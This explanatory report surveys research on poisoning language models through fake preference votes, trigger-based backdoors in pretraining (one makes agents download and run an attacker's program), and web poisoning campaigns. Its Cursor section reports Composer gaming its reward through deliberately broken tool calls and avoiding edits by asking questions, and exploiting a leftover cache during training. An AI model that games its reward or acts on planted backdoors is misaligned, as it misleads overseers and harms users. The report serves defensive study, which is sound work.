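The researchers trained Zephyr, which has about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 90% were ordinary rated answers from a public collection and 10% imitated the attacker's votes. In one experiment, the false votes were about invented animals, such as an African species called a wag. The researchers gave the model two statements, one treating the animal as real and one denying that it exists, and asked which was correct. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the training and 51% of the time afterwards. When the attacker's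 messages also included the plain question that other users might ask, the figure rose to 65%.

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so at 51% the votes had removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a clear preference for the lie. Still, 200 poisoned examples were enough to do this alongside 1,800 honest ones. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the damage.

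False financial news was easier to plant. The untrained model chose the false headlines 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to 81%. When the researchers mixed only 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean examples failed to dilute the poison because they were about other subjects. A model learns nothing about the stock market from honest votes on recipes and essays, whereas all the false votes push it in the same direction.

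In preference tuning, the attacker can choose a subject on which nobody else is voting. There is then no honest majority to limit the error, unlike in the averaged ratings discussed earlier, where everyone judged the same answer.

### Where the attack failed

The model mostly didn't repeat the invented facts and false news in its own writing. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead of offering two options, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but such an attack would take 5,000 false votes.

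Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a standard check on the identity of the website they contact. After training on 2,000 examples, again with 10% poisoned, the model left out the check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers think this was easier because the model already knew the insecure pattern and only had to use it more often, whereas with an invented animal it had to learn something new and override its existing answer. If they are right, the greatest danger from false votes is that they will make a model's existing bad behaviors more common.

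The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the test on invented facts with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. They call the effect comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. By those figures, DPO was much more resistant than KTO.

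The researchers simulated the votes and did not test a commercial service that collects real ones. They note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. The study did not test any defences, but a limit on each user's influence, like the one Bursztein recommended for spam reports, would probably stop one person from supplying 100 votes on the same false headline. Requests to choose between two ready-made answers would also be fairly easy to filter out. An attacker with many accounts and more varied requests would be harder to stop.

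### Documents with a hidden trigger

Attackers can also poison web text, since anyone can publish it and developers collect it in bulk for pre-training. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attack's success depends on that share.

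The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Each document started with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the bigger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, about one six-hundredth of the share assumed in earlier work.

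Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack reached an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the training set grows a hundredfold, but they warn that the exact form of such curves is uncertain.

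Clean text probably fails to dilute a backdoor because it never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model any other response to it. The result is also compatible with the theoretical limits on the share of malicious examples, because those limits concern a learner's average error, which is almost zero for a model that fails only after a phrase nobody else types.

More clean data can even help the attacker, up to a point. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to reply in German to someone called Michael. With 3,000 poisoned examples and 27,000 clean ones, the small open model Gemma-3-4b did this at most 43% of the time, averaged over three runs. With 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones, it reached 92%, though in a single run.

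In the same experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed varied. Gemma did not learn the habit from 750 poisoned examples in 30,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, learned it from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding much more clean data eventually weakened the effect, apparently once many training steps contained no poison. With 1,500, the effect persisted with as many as 400,000 clean examples. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

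### Surviving later training

A backdoor from pre-training also has to survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this with the gibberish models. In smaller experiments with the switch to German, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate fell almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion weights. However, these examples countered the backdoor fairly directly, and a developer unaware of a backdoor might not have suitable examples.

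*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that clean preference tuning with DPO deactivated a backdoor that had been planted during fine-tuning and made models comply with harmful requests.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to make the agents respond to any file path containing a certain company's name with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker. The largest agent produced this command at least once in 32 tries for 93% of the test requests with such a path.

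The trigger could easily turn up in normal work, so the attacker would not need access to the victim's computer. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command and did about as well on ordinary tests as agents trained on clean data, so a pre-release check that measured only ability would not have caught them.

This attack used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, over 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It still had some success on the largest model when 0.0005% of the training text was poisoned, or about half a million tokens. The attack worked much better on larger models, with a success rate of 93% on the agent with 4 billion weights, 52% on the one with 1.7 billion and 13% on the one with 0.6 billion. Commercial models are far larger but also go through more extensive later training, so it is hard to say whether the attack would work better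 or worse on them.

### False facts that compete with true ones

Most false claims on the web contradict true statements that the model also reads, and have no secret trigger. For these claims, the share of false statements matters a great deal. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training pre-trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 simple facts. Some statements were true, and others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. The researchers wrote them in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

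When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Even the 10% level included thousands of false passages, far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. The false passages had little effect at that level because nine times as many passages gave the right answer. The models' earlier training also seems to have helped, since they still gave the true answer more often when half the new statements were false.

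The experiment was much narrower than a real update, which would mix these facts with huge amounts of unrelated text, so it provides little evidence of how many false pages would change one fact in a commercial model. But it does show how such a change might escape notice. The model often switched to the false answers suddenly, between one saved version and the next, after a long period of little apparent change. Scores on tests of truthfulness and safe behaviour stayed mostly stable, although commonsense reasoning got clearly worse. Common facts were more vulnerable than specialised ones.

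Correcting a falsehood that a model has learned may not undo all its effects. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on real misinformation from Facebook and then tried to repair them. In some cases the repaired model answered the factual question correctly but still did badly at decisions that depended on the answer. A developer who checked only the factual question would think the repair had worked.

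The share also matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training text of small models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed the formula

damage ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share of the text, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and the length of its training. Suppose *a* were 1. A fixed amount of poison would then do a tenth of the damage in a training set ten times as large. With a backdoor, by contrast, the extra clean text might make no difference at all.

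### Campaigns to poison the web

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that activists started in January 2026 to damage AI models. They ask website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. The data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the activists promise a practically endless supply. On the project's website, they call machine intelligence a threat to the human species. A source told *The Register* that the activists work for major American AI companies.

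Halder and colleagues' results suggest that this will be difficult. The project is meant to make models worse in general, so it has to supply a noticeable share of all the code they train on. Its buggy code also competes with working code for the same tasks. Landymore also doubted that many sites would take part and said AI companies might filter the material out.

The Reddit group r/poison also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups post false stories that look like personal experiences, because AI companies value that kind of text. AdNews reports that they once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Donald Trump had died of rabies.

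That success probably did not involve any change to a model's weights. An AI search tool finds a few web pages, adds their text to the user's question and has a frozen model write an answer from them. A false page can affect the answer within hours, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the search stops returning it. Sellers also exploit this weakness. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, found peptide companies spamming a biohacking group on Reddit to influence AI answers. Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most often, which makes it an obvious target. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that the site now uses AI against such marketing.

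An answer based on search results depends directly on the handful of pages the search returns, not on the size of the web or the total number of false pages. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that when a system reads five planted documents, adding five or 15 honest ones may dilute or override them. An attacker therefore does best with a question that few honest pages discuss. Many honest pages should normally be available to counter a false claim about the president's death, so the rabies story suggests that the search returned a poor selection of pages.

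A before-and-after comparison, which could have settled the Tay case, would also show whether a campaign had changed a model's weights if the search tool was switched off. The DuckDuckGo case does not provide such evidence.

### From web comments to weights

Experiments give a better idea of whether planted pages could change a model's weights. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied automated comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the copies through the filters used to build an open training dataset.

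About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. An attacker would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of all pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, the attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones.

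The researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the results were:

| Planted share of text | After pre-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
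| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Poisoning even 0.001% of the text clearly changed the pre-trained model. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers, then removed most of the effect. It removed more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger as models grew. Later training may disturb a general preference between two companies more easily than a behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. The two studies also differ in training data and in how they measured success, so this explanation is uncertain.

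Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also compare saved copies of a page over time and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could help by requiring people to log in and limiting how fast they can post. But removing comments would not work for sites such as Reddit, where the comments are mainly what developers want to collect.

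## Cursor's Composer: retraining on users' reactions every few hours

In March 2026 the software company Cursor reported that training on users' reactions several times a day had improved Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Composer works as an agent inside Cursor's code editor, where it reads and changes files and runs commands. The programmer then keeps, corrects or undoes the result. The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid low scores without doing better work, and Cursor's engineers had to change the reward rules to stop this.

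### The five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version of Composer, and that the company turns billions of tokens of this use into rewards. Cursor then calculates how to change all the model's weights and tests the updated version. If there is no significant loss, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle repeats. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. Each version's weights stay fixed while people use it. Users got these versions through Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a much smaller model that completes code as people type.

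Users' reactions are most useful for training the version of the model they reacted to, which is one reason Cursor retrains Composer every few hours. A complaint about a habit the model has since lost teaches it little, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

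Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margin of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are good evidence that the training did what Cursor intended but weaker evidence that the code got better.

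### Broken tool calls

An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes a call is malformed and the software cannot carry it out. Cursor at first discarded examples with malformed calls, which probably looked like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then began to issue malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To see why, suppose that a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1. Discarding an example leaves the weights unchanged, just as a reward of 0 would. The average rewards are then:

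| Chance of success | Proper call | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the hard task, a broken call is better than an honest attempt as long as Cursor discards it. Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. Each failure after a proper call makes proper calls a little less likely on similar tasks, and other outputs must then become more likely because the probabilities of all outputs add to 100%. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the rule could have produced them without any planning by the model.

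Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem. They fixed it by counting broken calls as failures. With the rewards in the table, this makes a proper call the better choice on any task with some chance of success.

A data filter can therefore create an incentive of its own if the model's behaviour affects what gets discarded. BlenderBot 3's developers mostly filtered labels that came from users rather than the bot, whereas Composer could cause its own likely failures to be discarded.

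Limits on length can have a similar effect. Developers usually cap the length of an agent's attempts at a training task, and some discard attempts that exceed the cap. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which discarding these attempts made the model's outputs grow too quickly, presumably because the model was not penalized for exceeding the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from the practice in small trials and did not use it for Composer 2.

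Even when a broken tool call counts against the model, the penalty can be too weak to matter, because one bad call among hundreds hardly changes the final result of a long task. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor therefore added corrections at the point of the mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool it does not have. The training software inserts a reminder there listing the available tools and calculates how the reminder changes the probabilities of the model's next output. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the reminder.

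### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid being marked down for a bad edit by not writing the code. This trick was harder to recognise than the other one, because asking a question is often the right thing to do.

Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate, but they do not describe the quirk or the new rule.

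One possible fix is to penalize questions. With the rewards used above, an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. If a question earned −0.5, editing would be better whenever its chance of success was above 25%. But the penalty would also discourage questions that would have saved the user trouble.

Avoiding risky edits can also make a model look better. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. It then starts asking a question instead of editing on half the hard requests:

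| Behaviour | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits every time | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Asks on half the hard requests | 80 | 64 | 80% |

Users keep a larger share of the edits but end up with less useful code. Latency would probably fall too, because asking a question takes less time than making an edit. There is no sign that Cursor's reported gains came about this way, but kept edits per request would be a safer measure than the share of edits kept.

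### What the release tests can catch

Cursor requires each new version to pass tests before release, as Google's Bursztein recommended for spam filters, but Cursor has to run these tests several times a day. They include CursorBench, a private collection of tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that these tasks are vaguer and larger than those in public tests. The typical request is only 390 characters long, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code.

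Keeping the tasks private makes them harder to game. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training methods, Robinson (2026) described agents that searched a project's saved history or the web for the answers to a public test. Cursor responded by removing the history during the test and limiting which websites the agent could reach. Robinson said the company also keeps the code behind CursorBench out of its training data.

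This kind of gate is better at stopping a sudden failure than a slow decline. Suppose it has 500 tasks and the model solves 44% of them, Composer 1.5's score on one version of CursorBench. The usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a one-point loss would look like chance. If Cursor compared each version only with the one before, ten such losses could pass the gate in about two days. Running every task several times narrows the margin, and comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the total loss. Later proposals for limiting drift use fixed reference points like this.

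Monitoring live use provides far more data. If Composer edits code in half of one million requests, the margin of error on that rate is only 0.1 percentage points, so even a slight fall is detectable. This may be why monitoring revealed that Composer was asking too many questions. But someone has to choose what to count. The technical report lists a separate test for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. A model that never edited anything would pass, so developers also need to test whether the model edits code when it should.

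### Users as a check on gaming

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat in live training effectively becomes a bug report.

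The argument has some support. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulated one to earn more reward. Live training leaves no simulation to detect. A programmer who needs working software also has a stronger reason to reject bad code than a chatbot user has to reject a compliment.

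Cursor's own two examples are less convincing. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the company was discarding those examples, so users' reactions could not correct the model. In the other case, Jackson and colleagues give the credit to monitoring and do not mention complaints. Gaming in simulations is also sometimes caught. During training, Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file and reconstructed a missing programming interface from compiled Java code. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools.

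A more basic objection is that people accept work that is merely good enough. A programmer may keep a clumsy edit because fixing it isn't worth the time, or because its fault is not yet visible. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for months. The insecure code in the false-vote experiments would normally seem to work.

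Suppose programmers undo 10% of careful edits because they are long and hard to follow, but only 3% of shorter edits with a hidden fault for the same reason. The faulty edits then survive more often unless programmers undo at least another 7% of them because they spot the fault. Collecting billions more tokens would not remove this error, because it is systematic.

Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet when users cannot yet tell how good the edits are. Cursor could follow edits for longer, checking, for instance, whether they survive code review or cause failures later. But those results would arrive long after newer versions had replaced the model that wrote the code, and the five-hour cycle depends on fresh data.

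As tasks get longer, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours and judge a complete result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. A complete result shows whether a program runs, but it also gives the user more code to inspect at once, so hidden faults may get less attention than they do now.

### Users who want to do harm

Jackson and colleagues discuss a model that exploits its reward, but they do not mention that users might exploit the reward too. Someone could open many accounts, request code for an unusual task and keep only the edits that use a particular software package. If that package were malicious and the training made Composer suggest it more often, other programmers might install it.

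As with false votes on a chatbot's answers, Cursor's large batches would probably dilute such an attack only if honest users were also giving feedback on the same task. CursorBench would probably not detect the change unless one of its tasks called for that kind of package. An attacker could also see the effect of an attempt in the next version a few hours later and adjust.

Fast retraining would also help Cursor respond once it knew about the attack. Cursor can prepare and release a corrected model in an afternoon, while OpenAI needed about a day just to restore an earlier ChatGPT. Limiting each account's influence would make the attack more expensive, and Cursor may already do this. There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked Composer in this way.

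### Live training after March 2026

In its later accounts, Cursor puts more emphasis on simulated tasks and on slower use of feedback. Composer 2 learned from simulated coding sessions, and Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In mid-2026, Robinson described a process in which Cursor sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal. Cursor then uses them, along with A/B tests, to design better tests and harder training tasks for the next model. A user's approval helps developers decide what to teach and does not have to be the reward itself. This process is slower, but it gives people time to examine the feedback before a model learns from it.

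SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). That week the two companies released a joint model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes its training as a long run on selected and model-generated data, followed by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Neither this announcement nor the one for Composer 2.5 mentions updates from live use, so it is unclear whether Cursor still makes them. For the next model, Grok 4.7, Cursor focused reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, which would fit poorly into a five-hour cycle. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

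Similar training exists outside Cursor. OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router, though this is a limited example because the router does not write the answers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software for a loop much closer to Composer's. The software collects an agent's requests and responses along with users' decisions to accept or reject its work, converts those decisions into rewards and sends updated weights back to the agent. Such software makes live training easier to copy, but whoever runs it is still responsible for the filters, reward rules and release tests.

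## A small model that learns from its user every night

When Composer learned to avoid difficult work, Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward rules. A model that learns from one person on a phone or laptop would have no engineers watching it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a model on simulated users in 127 runs, the longest lasting a year. The users did not lie about their experience, so BlenderBot 3's troll filters would have caught little. The model often got worse anyway, in some runs because users politely thanked it for work it had not done.

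Most of the runs used a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. Its original weights stay frozen, and everything it learns goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each day the model attempts 30 tasks, a simulated user reacts to each attempt, and a judge decides which attempts become lessons. At night the system fine-tunes the adapter to imitate those attempts, along with recent lessons from earlier nights, and the model starts the next day with the updated adapter.

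The main setting was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model reads a request, searches, and either buys something or reaches the limit of 15 steps. WebShop then scores the purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the request. To track progress, Kongsilp regularly gave the model an exam of 50 other tasks and averaged the results on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Five ways of choosing lessons

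The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days, with four or five completed runs for each:

| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Whether the user praised the purchase | 42 |
| Model alone | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| Model hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | – | 14 |

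With the true outcome as judge, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and held. In a single year-long run, it ended at 61. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases averaged 67 points. After two weeks it bought something on 99%, and those purchases averaged 63. Those figures account for the whole rise, since 0.19 × 67 is about 13 and 0.99 × 63 is about 62. The model had learned to press "Buy Now", but its choice of products was no better than before. That may be because the judge accepted any purchase that scored at least 0.5, so the model learned as much from a mediocre match as from a perfect one.

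The stated verdict is a fixed rule that never misreads the user. In this experiment, the user called a purchase perfect only when it was, and said nothing a fifth of the time. The rule therefore accepted no failures, but it yielded at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of its five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed at 14 and 19.

### Judging its own work

When the model reviewed its own attempts, it improved quickly at first. By day 7 the runs averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14 every run had fallen below its day-7 score.

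Kongsilp then ran the version that hears the user for a year to see whether it would recover. The average of the five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and was 5 after a year, with three runs scoring zero. Changing the adapter did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs, including one that slowed its learning over time and two that froze older lessons. All four averaged 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 a week later.

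Failed attempts made up 17–47% of the model's lessons, which may have caused the decline, though the self-judging runs with more failures did not clearly end lower than those with fewer. When a judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and a successful second try supplied both a lesson and a pair of answers for preference tuning. Kongsilp never combined the true outcome with second tries, so they may have caused part of the decline.

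Larger models show a similar pattern when they grade themselves. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model with 7 billion weights answer each problem 32 times, then rewarded whichever final answer was most common. On a set of about 17,000 problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on the correct answers. After 400 to 600 updates it began to get worse, while the other model kept improving. It had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which made its 32 answers to each problem agree perfectly.

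He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with several methods that reward a model for confidence or agreement. They explain that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only where its preferences are right. The damage can also spread to other subjects. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on its own certainty about mathematics problems saw its score on one mathematics test fall from 68.4 to 2.8, and its scores on programming tests also fell sharply. Kongsilp's model wrote a short review of each attempt instead of measuring its own confidence, so its decline may have a different cause.

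### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp instead gave the judging to a second small model, which reads only the request, the user's words and what the user did next, not the attempt itself. This model is frozen, so the nightly training cannot change how it judges. It can answer yes, no or unclear, and only a yes produces a lesson directly.

Reader 1 learned from about 45,000 reactions, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. It did fairly well with a user who said plainly whether a purchase was right, and four of its five runs ended the two weeks at 34 to 59. Kongsilp then made the user more lifelike. If the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Another language model phrased the reactions to suit a personality, such as blunt, chatty or very polite.

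For this user, Kongsilp built Reader 2, which learned from reactions labelled by a much larger model, including invented examples of sarcasm and polite disappointment. It still made a serious mistake in one case, where a shopper wanted men's loafers and the small model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Reader 2 gave this reply the top score, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a training example.

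Three of the five runs learned from one to three such attempts on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 when the true outcome was used as the judge.

A few bad lessons could do this much damage because there were hardly any good ones. Runs that used a reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of what the model learned. The training also counted each step separately, so an attempt that ran out of time after 15 steps had about five times the influence of a successful purchase that took three steps. When Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and trained only after five new ones, two of five runs still collapsed.

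Once a model has stopped buying things, all its attempts fail, so even a perfect judge would have no good ones for it to learn from. A judge that accepts more of the failures can make the problem worse. Egashira and colleagues found that wrongful approvals do more harm than wrongful rejections, and this seems to apply here too, although their models were learning arithmetic.

### Correct lessons that did not last

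Reader 3 first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, grudging acceptance and thanks for the effort do not count. It checks whether the result was good only if the verdict is clear.

Kongsilp compared the last two readers on reactions recorded in the earlier runs. Reader 2 mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, and Reader 3 only 1.0%. But Reader 3 recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for Reader 2. The comparison probably makes Reader 3 look better than it is, because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's reply.

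The difference matters most on the first day, when failures are common. If the model buys nothing on 81% of its 30 tasks and half of those users give up, there are about 12 give-ups. At the measured rates, Reader 2 would turn about two of them into lessons, while Reader 3 would turn a give-up into a lesson on roughly one first night in eight. This rough estimate fits the results, in which one of the five runs with Reader 3 learned from a single give-up on the first night and collapsed to zero.

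The other four runs stood at 53 to 60 on day 14, but when Kongsilp extended them to 60 days they slowly declined, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. By then they were no better than the runs in which the model judged itself. Failures still made up only 2–10% of their lessons, but the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. Reader 3 accepted so few reactions that the model learned from only 10–13% of its own good attempts.

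The reason for this decline is unknown. A shortage of lessons may not be enough to explain it, since runs with Reader 1 had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains, though only for two weeks. Repetition may also have contributed. Every night, the system retrains on roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, each one drops out after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for more than three weeks. The model may therefore have fitted too closely to a handful of old purchases. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would show whether having few lessons causes the decline even when they are all correct.

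### Customers who could not see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. To test what happens when users do not know, Kongsilp moved the model to τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Success there depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. The customer may still leave happy after an agent charges the wrong card or fails to cancel a flight.

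Kongsilp trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on airline and shop customers for 30 days, with three runs for each model and judge. Reader 3 correctly read the customers' thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, a customer who wanted to cancel all upcoming flights thanked the agent warmly even though it had not completed the task.

Better reading could not have solved this, because the customer's words did not contain the missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically studies the same problem in training on people's judgements. If people see only part of what happens, the training favours whatever looks best to them, even when something else would serve them better.

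The larger model's overall exam score fell from 23% to 4% with Reader 3. With the true outcome as judge, it fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was then correct. About three quarters of those lessons came from the airline, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model's score rose from 28% to 35% on the airline's tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on the phone company's, which it never practised. Correct lessons can therefore make a model worse at other tasks if they come mostly from one kind of work.

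The results are less clear than the 80% figure suggests. The larger model's final gap between 4% and 13% could be chance, because there were only three runs of each kind. But the gap was wider on airline tasks, where the runs with Reader 3 ended at 2% and the others at 35%. The smaller model did no worse with Reader 3, ending at 15%, compared with 13% when it learned from the true outcome.

Research with real people supports the idea that customers often misjudge success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of this benchmark. Of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes. Some may have been right, because the benchmark accepts only one final database state and can miss other valid solutions. A few of Kongsilp's "failures" may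 therefore have been acceptable.

### What the correlation of −0.81 means

Kongsilp pooled 97 two-week WebShop runs and compared the share of failed attempts among each run's lessons with its final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always had lower final scores. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, which all had high scores and no failed attempts among their lessons.

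Part of this correlation is circular, because poor performance also produces bad lessons. Suppose a reader says yes to 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones, the rates that Kongsilp measured for shop customers on τ²-bench before any training. For every 1,000 attempts, its lessons would be:

| Tasks completed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
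| 80% | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 50% | 250 | 30 | 11% |
| 20% | 100 | 48 | 32% |
| 5% | 25 | 57 | 70% |

The reader is equally accurate in every row, but the lessons get much worse as the model gets weaker. A filter that looks safe when tested on a capable model may therefore fail with a weak one, or after an update weakens the model. At the start, the smaller model completed 5% of the shop tasks.

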